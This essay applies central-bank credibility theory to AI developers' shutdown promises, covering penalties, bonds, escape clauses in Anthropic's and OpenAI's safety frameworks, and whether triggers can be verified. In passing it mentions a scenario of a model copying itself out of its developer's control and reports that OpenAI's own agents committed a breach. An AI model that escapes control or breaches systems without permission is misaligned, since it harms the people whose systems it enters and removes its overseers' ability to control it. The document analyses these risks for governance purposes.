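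This suspicion costs a committed company about $1.8 million in business before each incident, because customers expect it to run the faulty model for 0.9 days on average, even though it always shuts the model down at once. Backus and Driffill used the same logic to explain why trying to lower inflation may cause a recession even when prices can adjust freely.

The result changes when incidents are rare. If d is below 0.5, as it is when incidents come eight periods apart, an uncommitted company values the future too little to imitate a committed one, so it breaks its promise at the first opportunity. A single kept promise is then enough to identify a committed company. Rarity therefore weakens the incentive to behave well but makes good behaviour more informative, although customers have to wait for an incident to learn which kind of company they are dealing with.

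The company may also have changed by then. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could reassure rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that the standard theory treats an actor's type as fixed, although leaders leave or change their minds. They also warn that an aggressive state could act with restraint until AI gave it a decisive advantage, then break its word. An AI company whose products suddenly became far more valuable would face a milder temptation to do the same.

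Some evidence suggests that reputation matters in practice. King and Lu infer from the Survey of Professional Forecasters that American monetary policy lacked commitment before 1980 and had it afterwards, and they find that changes in reputation are central to understanding inflation. But the Federal Reserve gives the public new evidence about its commitment every month, while an AI company can't show that it follows its rule until its first serious incident. A committed company that doesn't want to lose business in the meantime needs others to believe its commitment from the day it publishes the rule.

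### Giving the decision to someone stricter

One such commitment is to let someone else decide. Rogoff (1985) showed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does. The banker needs no rule, because people know her priorities and expect lower inflation when she does what she thinks best.

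The AI counterpart is a head of safety with the power to switch a model off. Suppose she gives harm four times the weight that the company does. She will stop the faulty model after half a day instead of two days, and customers who know her will expect her to. The company's loss falls from $2 million to $125,000, even though it made no promise.

Rogoff also found that a central banker who cares too much about inflation lets employment swing too widely when the economy suffers a large shock, so the ideal appointee puts a large but limited extra weight on inflation. A head of safety could make the same kind of mistake by switching off a hospital's triage system when doing so is more dangerous than the fault.

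Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposed changing the banker's pay instead of her character. In his basic model, tying her pay to actual inflation removes the inflation bias, and she still responds optimally to shocks. This works even if she has private information, as is normal in an AI incident. For example, the executive who decides on a shutdown might receive a bonus of 1% of the company's profit. If each extra day of running the model earns the company $2 million, it adds $20,000 to her bonus, before any deduction for harm. If the company deducts $20,000 from her bonus for every day the model runs after the trigger, she gains nothing by keeping it running when customers expected a shutdown.

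Both arrangements fail if the company can cancel them during an incident. McCallum raised this objection, arguing that a contract only relocates the problem. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, argues that delegation does not improve credibility when the government can reverse it freely. He found that a cost of replacing the banker can improve a poor outcome but makes the best policy less credible. Rotondi (2000), in a paper of the same title, questions his conclusion that only prohibitive replacement costs would be enough. Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, answer McCallum more directly by arguing that political institutions can slow down the rewriting of a contract, make it less rewarding or prevent it.

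An AI company's credibility therefore depends on how hard it is to overrule the person who decides. If the head of safety reports to the chief executive, he can overrule her with one phone call. If only the board can overrule her, he has to assemble the directors and persuade them, which takes time and leaves a written record. That may be enough to protect her decision in an incident that lasts one night, but directors who hold shares also want the revenue.

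Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less financial stake in the company. Its trustees are not allowed to hold the company's stock directly, and they elect a majority of its board. This could protect a strict head of safety, because a chief executive who wanted to dismiss her might have to explain himself to directors the trustees chose. But the trustees do not run incident responses, and they can do little when a decision must be made overnight. The trust's powers can also be amended. Central banks have a similar weakness, since governments still largely control who runs them, as Dziuda and Pflueger point out.

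### Legal force

People have more reason to believe a company will follow its rule when the enforcer is someone the company can't fire, such as a state attorney general, rather than its own head of safety. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million from a developer that violates its own framework or makes materially false or misleading statements about complying with it.

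Federal law covers a wider range of promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. It treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead, so it can act even if the company was sincere when it made a time-inconsistent promise. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and a published shutdown rule is a similar statement. A first case usually ends in an order, and the company faces financial penalties if it violates that order.

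Legal penalties add to the cost of lost trust. Suppose the attorney general were certain to collect the full $1 million from the company that had promised an immediate shutdown. Breaking the promise would then cost $2.8 million when incidents are frequent, well above the $2 million gain from doing so, but $1.86 million when they are rare, which is still slightly too little. The penalty is far from certain, however, because someone has to discover the breach and a court has to agree that the wording was a promise. A fixed maximum also matters less as companies grow, since a $1 million fine would do little to deter a developer that earns $100 million from a weekend of operation.

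Penalties also give companies a reason to promise less, by writing "we may suspend the service" instead of "we will suspend it within four hours". The harm is limited because customers can learn from which wording a company chooses. Without a penalty, committed and uncommitted companies will both write the strict version. A penalty for breaking a strict promise gives an uncommitted company reason to choose the vague one, so customers can tell the two apart before an incident. A committed company, which was losing $1.8 million per incident to suspicion, should welcome the penalty. This only works if the penalty is larger than the gain from breaking the promise, and if customers notice the difference between "will" and "may" and act on it.

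Legislators can set a minimum where customers don't. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that under Illinois's SB 315, auditors check whether a company follows its own framework. A vague framework makes that audit easy to pass. A proposed federal bill would also have auditors assess whether the company's measures are adequate for catastrophic risks, so vague wording would no longer protect the company. But as drafted, the bill seems to give nobody the power to make the company follow the auditor's advice.

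### Money at risk

A company can also hand over the money in advance. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would write the scenarios. These might include a cyberattack that spreads until it disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, or a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so that nobody is sure how dangerous it is.

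AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario. Each plan would name the threshold for action, the action and the resources set aside for it. The filings would be dated and follow a standard format, so the authority could compare them and look for gaps. If a developer planned to cut off a faulty model while a hospital planned to rely on that model in an emergency, the authority could tell both in advance.

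Mengesha's main concern is coordination. He cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing to a common fund when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay. He thinks each person became less sure that the others would act and so saw less point in acting alone. Published plans would reduce that doubt even if nobody enforced them.

He also wants to discourage "cheap talk", meaning announcements that cost nothing to make. Companies would post bonds or buy insurance, and forfeit the money if they failed to act after their declared trigger occurred. Companies with good plans could get easier access to government contracts and public computing power, or more lenient treatment from regulators.

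In the running example, a bond of a little over $2 million would make the promise of immediate shutdown credible by itself, even for a company with no track record, and however rare incidents were. It also addresses Patell and Guest's worry about changes of management, since the company would lose the same money under a new chief executive. Insurance is less reliable. If the insurer paid for the breach, the company would lose nothing that night, so the policy would have to exclude deliberate breaches or become much more expensive after one.

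Agreeing on the size of the bond is harder than agreeing on the principle. Outsiders don't know how much a company would gain by carrying on, and the company has an incentive to understate it. Two years of growth may also make a bond that looks large today seem small.

The proposal leaves other problems open, several of which Mengesha lists himself. Organisations may file detailed plans they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out. Companies may press the panel to leave out awkward scenarios, and officials may press for ones that expand their powers. If the panel picks the wrong scenarios, everyone may feel prepared for an event that never happens. Someone also has to decide that a trigger has occurred before anyone can forfeit a bond, and a company that chooses its own trigger can choose one that will rarely occur.

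Two features weaken the registry as a source of public trust. First, Mengesha would allow the authority to keep the filings confidential and publish only the scenarios. That protects sensitive information, but customers can't plan around commitments they can't read. Second, the minimal version he thinks could start soon has scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, but no bonds. He argues that an imperfect registry now is better than a perfect one later, which is reasonable if the aim is for agencies and companies to learn each other's plans. But a registry without bonds does much less to persuade sceptics that a company will follow its plan when that becomes expensive.

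### Promises among rivals

When a company shuts down, part of its loss is business that goes to competitors. Employees of the leading AI companies described this pressure in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta...*). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it.

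The statement has no trigger, action or deadline, so it is not a response rule, and it commits nobody to slow down. It matters for credibility mainly because the signatories admit that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Customers should consider that pressure when they read a company's promise to pause development.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. The comparison suits a long pause in development better than a short shutdown after an incident. Suppose several companies' models share a flaw, and one company gains $2 million a day by keeping its model running, half of it from keeping customers who would otherwise move to a rival. If all the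 companies shut down together, those customers have no rival to move to, so the gain falls to $1 million a day and the temptation falls from $2 million to $500,000.

But a company that kept running while its rivals shut down could also take their customers. If that raised its gain to $3 million a day, the temptation would be $4.5 million, more than if it had never joined the agreement. Few customers will move a payroll system over a weekend, so a joint promise probably helps with short shutdowns. But if development halted for six months, a company that carried on could build a better model and take much of the market. Still, companies do sometimes stop alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a breach by the company's own AI agents that July had forced it to pause its model training, according to Axios.

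Joint promises also carry a legal risk. US antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict trade unreasonably, and an agreement to hold back products can look like an agreement to limit supply. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, a signatory quoted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, expected a coordinated slowdown to raise "a host of" antitrust and other issues. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

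The suit gives companies a reason to phrase their rules carefully, even though its claims are allegations rather than rulings and public support for a policy falls short of a contract. One company can adopt the rule "We will suspend our agents if they enter systems without permission" on its own. "We will suspend ours if our competitors suspend theirs" does more to reduce the fear of losing customers, but it reads like one side of an agreement. A legislature can avoid this problem by requiring every developer to shut down after the same trigger, because companies don't need to agree with each other to obey a statute.

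## Escape clauses: how much freedom a rule should leave

A statute that requires every developer to shut down after the same trigger will sometimes require the wrong response. Suppose a hospital moved its triage to the AI agent from the Friday-night example after the company had drawn up its list of exempt emergency services. When the agent opens the payroll database, the four-hour rule applies to the hospital too. The hospital needs six days to return to its old system, and until then a shutdown would endanger more patients than the fault does.

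The best argument for discretion is that no list of exemptions can cover every customer and every kind of incident. It is the best because it doesn't assume that anyone is weak or greedy. *Monetary Policy Strategies* (Flood and Isard, 1988) makes the same point about central banks. Bankers learn from experience how to handle events that recur, and they can write those responses into a rule. Wars, market panics and major inventions are too rare for that, and Flood and Isard thought it "far fetched" to commit to a response before one happens. After the October 1987 stock market crash, most people agreed on roughly what central banks should do, but nobody was sure how much of the extra money to leave in the system once prices had settled. An AI developer may likewise know in advance that it should switch off a faulty agent, but not what would make it safe to switch the agent back on.

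Adding more exceptions to a rule would help only up to a point. Flood and Isard doubted that the public could check whether a central bank was following a complicated rule that it revised with every new estimate of how the economy works. Brendon and Ellison (2017), in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, add that people find a simple promise easier to plan around than one like "zero taxes, but not yet," which only weakly shapes their expectations.

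Brendon and Ellison also describe what happens when a policymaker who has made a commitment discovers that the world differs from what she assumed. She can start over, which breaks the commitment. She can try to do what she would have promised had she known, which is hard to work out and may no longer be possible. Or she can keep the old promise anyway. They propose looking for policies that stay defensible at every date, even if they are never the best choice.

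Flood and Isard proposed keeping a simple rule but letting the central bank override it if the bank accepts a penalty. An *escape clause* is the part of a rule that specifies who may set it aside, when, and with what penalty.

### Comparing a rule, discretion and a clause

The earlier example of the faulty AI model assumed that every day of running did harm. To include the hospital, let e be the number of days for which the model should keep running because an earlier shutdown would do more harm. The company's loss becomes

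*loss = (a/2)(x − e)² − b(x − xᵉ)*

As before, x is the number of days the model runs and xᵉ is the number expected. We keep a = 1 and b = 2, with amounts in millions of dollars. Harm is now lowest when the company runs the model for exactly e days, and stopping too early is as bad as stopping too late. Suppose e is 0 in nine incidents out of ten and 6 in the tenth, the hospital case.

Customers' guesses are right on average, so over many incidents the revenue from unexpected days cancels out the business lost beforehand. That leaves only the first term and any cost of using a clause.

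A rigid rule of immediate shutdown does no harm in the nine ordinary incidents. In the hospital case the harm is ½ × 6² = 18, so the average loss over the ten incidents is 1.8.

Under discretion, the company runs the model for two days longer than it should, as in the earlier example. It stops after two days in an ordinary incident and after eight in the hospital case. The harm is ½ × 2² = 2 every time, so the average loss is 2.0. The rigid rule is slightly better here, but discretion would be better if the hospital case made up more than one in nine incidents.

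Suppose the company may set the rule aside if it pays 3. In an ordinary incident, setting it aside would gain the company only 2, so it shuts the model down. In the hospital case, running the model for eight days instead of none reduces harm by 16 and earns 16, so the company pays. The loss is zero in the nine ordinary incidents and 2 + 3 = 5 in the hospital case, or 0.5 on average.

If setting the rule aside adds only 1 to the company's loss, the company does it every time, because it gains 2 even in an ordinary incident. It then behaves exactly as it would under discretion but loses 1 more, for an average loss of 3.0.

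| | Days run, ordinary incident | Days run, hospital case | Days expected | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Discretion | 2 | 8 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Clause that costs 3 to use | 0 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Clause that costs 1 to use | 2 | 8 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

A clause that is too easy to use is therefore worse than none. In this example, the clause beats the rigid rule only if the burden of using it is above 2, so that the company doesn't use it in ordinary incidents, and below 16, so that the burden doesn't cancel out the benefit. Above 32, the company would not use the clause even for the hospital.

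These figures count the payment as pure waste. Flood and Isard assumed instead that the policymaker bears the cost but society loses nothing, as when a central banker forfeits a bonus. If the company pays the 3 to its customers and their gain is counted, the average loss falls from 0.5 to 0.2. With the cheap clause, it falls from 3.0 to 2.0, which is still worse than the rigid rule.

Even a well-designed clause hurts the company in ordinary incidents. Customers know that the model will keep running for eight days in one incident out of ten, so they expect an average of 0.8 days and buy 1.6 less beforehand. This reduction also applies in the other nine incidents, when the company shuts the model down at once.

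It may be better to make the rule less harmful to follow. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, commits the company to replacing a dangerous model with one below the danger threshold if it cannot adequately protect the model even with temporary measures. If the hospital could move to a weaker model in one day instead of six, the rigid rule's average loss would fall from 1.8 to 0.05. The clause that costs 3 would then do more harm than good, because the company would gain 4.5 by using it in the hospital case, and the average loss would stay at 0.5.

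### Who sets the price, and who notices

In Flood and Isard's model, a rule that the central bank can override at a penalty does better than either the rule or discretion alone if the distortion that tempts the bank is small compared with the largest shocks it may face. If the temptation is large and the shocks are mild, a rigid rule is best. They warn that their result does not justify "announcing a rule but not taking the rule seriously", which they thought some countries had done.

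Rogoff recommended a central banker stricter than society, but others wanted one who shared society's priorities. A penalty for breaking the rule already counters the temptation to put revenue first, and a strict head of safety may refuse to use the escape clause when the hospital needs it.

Flood and Isard thought that governments might have to experiment to find the right penalty for breaking a rule. One possible penalty is hostile questioning by elected officials, but that works badly if the rule is too vague for anyone to tell whether the central bank broke it.

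In 1992, the political economist Susanne Lohmann added an escape clause to Rogoff's strict central banker. In her model, the government can overrule the banker but suffers a penalty for doing so. The banker knows that the government will accept the penalty in an extreme crisis, so she gives way before it has to. In an AI company, the chief executive might be able to overrule the head of safety only by calling a board meeting and publishing his reasons. He wouldn't do that to finish a customer's month-end accounts, but he would to keep the hospital's triage system running. The head of safety knows this, so she keeps the system running herself and he doesn't need to invoke the clause.

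In later work on what she calls audience costs, Lohmann argues that the penalty for overriding an institution depends on what the public believes and how it reacts, and that some breaches damage an institution's credibility while others go unnoticed. Some economists had treated the penalty as infinite and others as zero. On her account, a developer that announces an exception in a change log that few people read may face almost no penalty, whatever its policy says about accountability.

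Developers also have a reason to prefer a low penalty for using the escape clause. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) describes the penalty for breaking a promise as a key reason governments hold back from strong commitments on exchange rates. In the worked example, the company would choose a penalty of 3 over a penalty of 1, because its own average loss is much lower at 3. But a company that fears it has underestimated how often the hospital case will arise may still choose a low penalty.

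### When people expect the clause to be used

An escape clause with the right penalty for using it can still fail if people lose faith in it. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studied governments that had promised a fixed exchange rate but could devalue in a crisis if they accepted some political damage. His main example was the European Monetary System, in which member countries fixed their currencies against each other.

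Suppose workers come to believe that the government will devalue after even a moderate shock. They demand higher wages now, so unemployment rises if the government then keeps the exchange rate fixed. Because devaluing would reduce that unemployment, the government becomes willing to accept the political damage of devaluing after a smaller shock than before. The change in expectations alone has made the workers' belief correct.

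In one of Obstfeld's numerical examples, the best escape clause produces a loss of 1.90, compared with 2.16 for a permanently fixed exchange rate, on a scale where perfect commitment gives zero. But the same clause, with the same political penalty, also has a second stable outcome with a loss of 2.65. The government devalues in about 14% of periods in the better outcome and about 45% in the worse one.

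Choosing a government that is less inclined to give in doesn't necessarily solve this. When Obstfeld modeled such a government, he found three possible outcomes. The best was better than a fixed exchange rate, but the worst was almost as bad as having no rule at all. The problem disappeared in an example where the government was fairly unyielding and the temptation to give in was small. Where a bad outcome is a serious risk, he suggests, it may be better to make the penalty for devaluing large enough to rule it out.

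The equation for the AI model omits this danger because it assigns a day's revenue the same value to the company whatever customers expect. A real company may run short of cash if customers who doubt its promise leave beforehand. If that makes each day of running worth 3 to the company instead of 2, its gain from using the clause in an ordinary incident rises from 2 to 4.5, which is more than the price of 3. The company then uses the clause, so the customers were right to leave, even though it would have shut down immediately if they had stayed.

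In this example, raising the price to 5 would prevent the bad outcome and add only 0.2 to the average loss. Obstfeld doubted that anyone knows an economy well enough to make such adjustments, and outsiders know even less about an AI company's finances. Still, the example suggests that it is better to set the price too high than too low, because a price of 5 when 3 would do adds a small loss in rare emergencies, while a price of 1 makes the rule ineffective.

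### Suspending the gold standard

The gold standard shows that people can keep trusting a rule while it is suspended. A country on the gold standard promised to exchange its money for gold at a fixed price. In a major war, governments often stopped doing so in order to print money and borrow. Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland argued in *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (1995) that such suspensions were part of the rule. People understood that a government could stop paying out gold in a grave emergency it had not caused, and that it would resume at the old price afterwards. Britain suspended payment in 1797, during its wars with France, and resumed at the old price in 1821.

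This understanding worked as an escape clause without needing a statute. A war is visible to everyone, and few people would suspect a government of starting one to avoid paying out gold. The return to gold at the old price mattered just as much, because lenders could accept paper money during the war if they expected it to regain its full value in gold. Resuming gold payments at that price was painful, since prices had to fall after the wartime inflation, so a government that did it gave lenders evidence about how it would behave in the next war.

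The comparison with AI is weaker on the first point. The hospital's six days are a private matter between the hospital and its supplier, and outsiders would find it even harder to assess an engineer's view that the password problem was a fluke. The second point applies easily to AI, because a developer can state in advance when an exception will end and customers can see whether it does.

### Setting a limit instead of an exception

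A rule can also allow *bounded discretion*, letting the company use its judgement within a fixed limit without having to define an emergency. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (2005), Susan Athey, Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe considered a central bank that knows things about the economy that the public cannot observe. Society wants the bank to use that knowledge but also to resist the temptation to create surprise inflation. They found that, under fairly general conditions, the best arrangement is a cap on inflation, below which the bank can do as it likes. The stronger the temptation is compared with the value of the bank's private knowledge, the lower the cap should be, and in severe cases the bank should have no discretion.

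The same is true of the AI example if legitimate needs for delay vary smoothly. Suppose the need, e, is equally likely to be any number of days from 0 to 6, and only the company knows it. Discretion still loses 2.0 on average. The best fixed deadline is three days, with an average loss of 1.5. A cap that lets the company stop the model whenever it likes, but no later than day four, reduces the average loss to about 1.1. The company still runs the model too long when the need is small, but it can't use an invented need to justify running it for a week.

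In this example the best cap is 6 − b days, so it falls by one day for every extra $1 million of daily revenue. At $3 million a day the cap is three days, and the company has no real discretion left because it always runs the model up to the cap.

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos studied a similar problem, in which a person will be tempted to spend too much but may also have real needs she cannot foresee. They showed that the best plan always includes a minimum level of saving, and worked out when that minimum is enough on its own, which depends on how her possible needs are distributed.

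The hospital example shows why the distribution matters. The need there is either zero or six days, and the best single cap is about 14 hours, with an average loss of 1.6, hardly better than the rigid rule. A rule that allowed only immediate shutdown or a full six-day handover would do far better. In an ordinary incident, six needless days would cause harm of 18 and earn only 12, so the company would shut down at once. In the hospital case it would choose the handover. The average loss would be zero, without any penalty. But this works only if daily revenue stays below $3 million and whoever wrote the rule correctly guessed that a handover takes six days.

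An escape clause with limits suits small overruns, which are much more common than emergencies. The October 2024 entry in Anthropic's public record of its policy's history (Anthropic, 2026) lists several cases in which the company had not met the letter of its own rules. In one, it finished a round of safety tests three days after a three-month deadline. The company explained that the delay had allowed better testing and judged the risk minimal. It then extended the interval to six months and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

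A longer interval may have been justified, since Anthropic also found that the short one pushed its teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. But a three-day overrun doesn't by itself justify adding three months. Allowing overruns of up to two weeks, with a published explanation each time, would have covered this one and kept the deadline in place.

### The clauses developers have written

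The escape clauses that AI companies have published are about rivals. They do not deal with customers whom a shutdown would hurt.

Anthropic (2023) put the first escape clause in the main text of its original policy, in the passage on updates. In an "extreme emergency", the company "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only after consulting governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

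In a footnote to the same document, Anthropic said that when it measured how much risk its own model added, it would not count ordinary competitors' models as part of the existing danger. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and wrote that catastrophic risk from other models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours".

The 2024 version reversed that position, also in a footnote. If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

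*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, points out that this footnote made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle. Many readers still took the promise to pause as binding. Readers who overlook such a clause don't lower their expectations, so they feel deceived when they later find it.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a similar clause from April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the situation had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably compared with the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew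 criticism as soon as it appeared.

OpenAI may soon replace it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August the company was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it first gave a model its highest rating for cybersecurity risk.

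Anthropic changed its approach again when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under the July 2026 version, the company may proceed despite a high level of risk across the industry, partly on the grounds that its own systems add relatively little. If that argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. The report must explain how rivals' safeguards compare, how the comparison affected the decision, and what the company did to encourage regulation.

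The theory suggests five questions to ask about each clause: what event allows its use, who decides, what penalty follows, what the public learns, and how the rule comes back into force.

| Clause | Event | Who decides | Cost of use | Public record | Return to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Extreme emergency, with a reckless state as the example | Board, after consulting the trust and governments | Having to make the case | The case, "to the extent possible" | None stated |
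| Anthropic, 2024 | Rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Board, after consulting the trust | Lobbying for regulation | Change log and a statement on overall risk | None stated |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | "We" | Checks by the company itself | Public acknowledgement | None stated |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | High industry-wide risk, with a small share from Anthropic | Board and trust must both approve | Extra approval and analysis | Risk report, with redactions | New report every three to six months |

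OpenAI's event is the easiest for outsiders to check because a release is public, though people can still dispute what counts as "high-risk" or "comparable". Anthropic's 2024 clause could apply when a rival was merely about to pass a threshold, so applying it might require guessing about a model that nobody outside the rival company had seen. The 2023 emergency was far narrower, but the words "such as" meant that others could also qualify.

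The 2026 version is the strictest about who decides, because the trust can refuse. In 2024 the board only had to consult the trust. No clause gives the final decision to anyone outside the company's governance, although the 2023 version at least required discussion with governments.

All four look like cheap clauses in the terms of the worked example, and that is their weakest point. None requires the company to pay anything, and a public statement hurts the company only if people react to it. The 2024 duty to lobby for regulation might not be a burden, since a company that has just lost ground to a careless rival would probably want the government to restrain that rival.

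Tying the clause to a rival's carelessness makes it more dangerous that the clause is so easy to invoke. A careless rival weakens the case for restraint, because some of the harm will happen anyway. It also means restraint loses the company more business, because customers can leave for the rival's product. Suppose the harm a company can prevent by stopping (a) falls from 1 to 0.5, while its gain from each day of running (b) rises from 2 to 3. The temptation to break the rule, b²/2a, then rises from 2 to 9. The clause becomes available just when the company most wants to use it, and outsiders can't tell whether the company acted because of the argument about risk or because it was losing customers.

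Such clauses are a reasonable choice because a company that pauses alone may do little for public safety, and a company that promises to pause regardless of rivals might break that promise the first time it is tested. But Williams and Freund note that using the clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when that wasn't true. Several companies could also use the same argument in turn, each pointing to those that had already lowered their safeguards. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective would slow this lowering of safeguards but not stop it.

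Only the 2026 version has anything like a provision for returning to an earlier standard. In each new risk report, the company must explain again why it is going ahead, and the board and trust must approve the decision again if the comparison with rivals still plays a major role. This resembles an exception that expires unless someone renews it, but it is weaker than the British promise to resume paying gold at the old price, because renewing a decision to proceed does not restore an earlier standard.

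A short clause could improve the Friday-night rule on all five points. If a hospital that is not on the exempt list states in writing that it cannot yet switch to a backup, the head of safety may keep the agent running for that hospital alone, for up to six days. Each time, the company pays $3 million into a compensation fund for its customers and publishes the decision within a day. The agent shuts off on the seventh day, and any further extension requires a new decision and a new payment. The customer with the month-end accounts would not qualify. The clause still works only if the hospital's statement is true and someone other than the company can check it.

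## Verifiability: who can tell that a trigger has been met

The hospital knows whether it can switch to a backup, and the developer can find out by asking. Other customers see on Saturday that the agent is still running there, but they know only that the four-hour deadline has passed. To enforce the rule, someone has to establish what happened at the hospital and convince people who were not there.

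Economists who study contracts call an event *observable* if the people who deal with a company can see it, and *verifiable* if an outside party, such as a court or an auditor, can establish that it happened. Much of what happens in an AI incident is neither. On the Friday night, an engineer knows within an hour that the agent opened the payroll database. Customers can see a shutdown but not the reason for it, and if the company leaves the agent running, they see nothing unusual. An auditor could establish from the access logs that the agent opened the database, if the company kept the logs and nobody edited them.

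The evidence a commitment needs depends on who enforces it. A head of safety who can shut the system down herself only needs to know that the incident happened. Reputational penalties depend on what customers can observe. A fine or a forfeited bond needs a verifiable event, because the company will contest the penalty. The commitments that are hardest to escape can therefore be used for the fewest events.

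### A good reason that nobody else can see

*Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (Canzoneri 1984; journal version 1985) studies a central bank whose reasons the public cannot check. In this kind of model, inflation is roughly the growth of the money supply minus the growth in people's demand for money, so a bank that has promised zero inflation must forecast demand. Suppose it forecasts 5 percent growth in demand and lets the money supply grow by 5 percent, but demand grows by only 3 percent. Inflation is then 2 percent. The public sees all these figures except the forecast, so it cannot tell whether the bank made an honest mistake or forecast 3 percent and added 2 to raise employment.

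This weakens the reputation mechanism that Barro and Gordon described, because people no longer know when to withdraw their trust. In Canzoneri's solution, people pick a limit and expect high inflation for a while whenever actual inflation exceeds it, whatever the reason. The bank then has no incentive to cheat. But a bad forecast will sometimes push inflation over the limit, and people will then punish an honest bank. They can't forgive it, because a bank that expected forgiveness would start to cheat.

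An AI developer with a private reason for delay has the same difficulty. Suppose half of all developers are strict and delay a shutdown only in a case like the hospital's, which arises in one incident out of ten. The other half are lenient and always delay. In twenty incidents, ten at each kind of developer, customers see one delay from the strict developers and ten from the lenient ones. A customer who sees only the delay should lower her estimate of the chance that the developer is strict from 50% to about 9%. If the developer could prove the hospital's need, her estimate would stay at 50%, since both kinds would have delayed.

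A strict company that foresees this may switch the hospital off to protect its name. In *What Kind of Transparency?*, a later model of a central bank with private information, policy likewise both responds to a shock and gives the public a clue about what the bank knows. Proof of the reason would let the company do what is right for the hospital without looking lenient.

### Measures that outsiders can check

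If outsiders cannot check the reason, a rule can be based on something they can check. Kehoe and Atkeson (2006), in *The Advantage of Transparency in Monetary Policy Instruments*, compare policy instruments on two properties. *Tightness* is how closely an instrument is linked to inflation, and *transparency* is how easily people can monitor it. Tightness is always desirable, but transparency is valuable only when the government cannot commit itself, because people who are sure the government will keep its promise don't need to monitor it.

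They apply this to the old question of whether a central bank should promise a fixed exchange rate or a fixed growth rate for the money supply. Anyone can look up an exchange rate, which makes it the better choice if the two are equally tight and the government can't commit. *On the Optimal Choice of a Monetary Policy Instrument* (Atkeson, Chari and Kehoe, 2007) adds interest rates to the comparison, which are also easy to see and which a central bank can make tight.

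In AI, measures that are easy to check are seldom closely related to the danger. California's SB 53, for example, sets a threshold for training computation. An auditor can compare a developer's count with its computing bills, but the count is only loosely related to what a model can do once someone gives it passwords and a browser. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that such thresholds cannot account for AI agents, and that better criteria would include an agent's autonomy, the tools it can use and the setting it works in. Those criteria are more closely related to the danger, but two honest auditors could disagree about how autonomous an agent is.

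An imperfect trigger that outsiders can check may be better than a perfect one that they can't. In the running example, discretion costs the company an average of $2 million per ordinary incident. A promise based on a trigger that only the company can see doesn't reduce that loss if the company breaks it whenever nobody can tell. Suppose customers can check a trigger that covers six incidents in ten, and the company keeps its promise in those six. The average loss then falls to $800,000, a saving of $1.2 million. But the cruder trigger may also cause needless shutdowns, and if these cost more than $1.2 million per incident on average, the saving disappears. Developers may also learn to stay just below the trigger.

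### The zone of ambiguity

Even the developer may not know whether a model has met a capability trigger. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said that its preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but the company often could not tell whether they had passed them.

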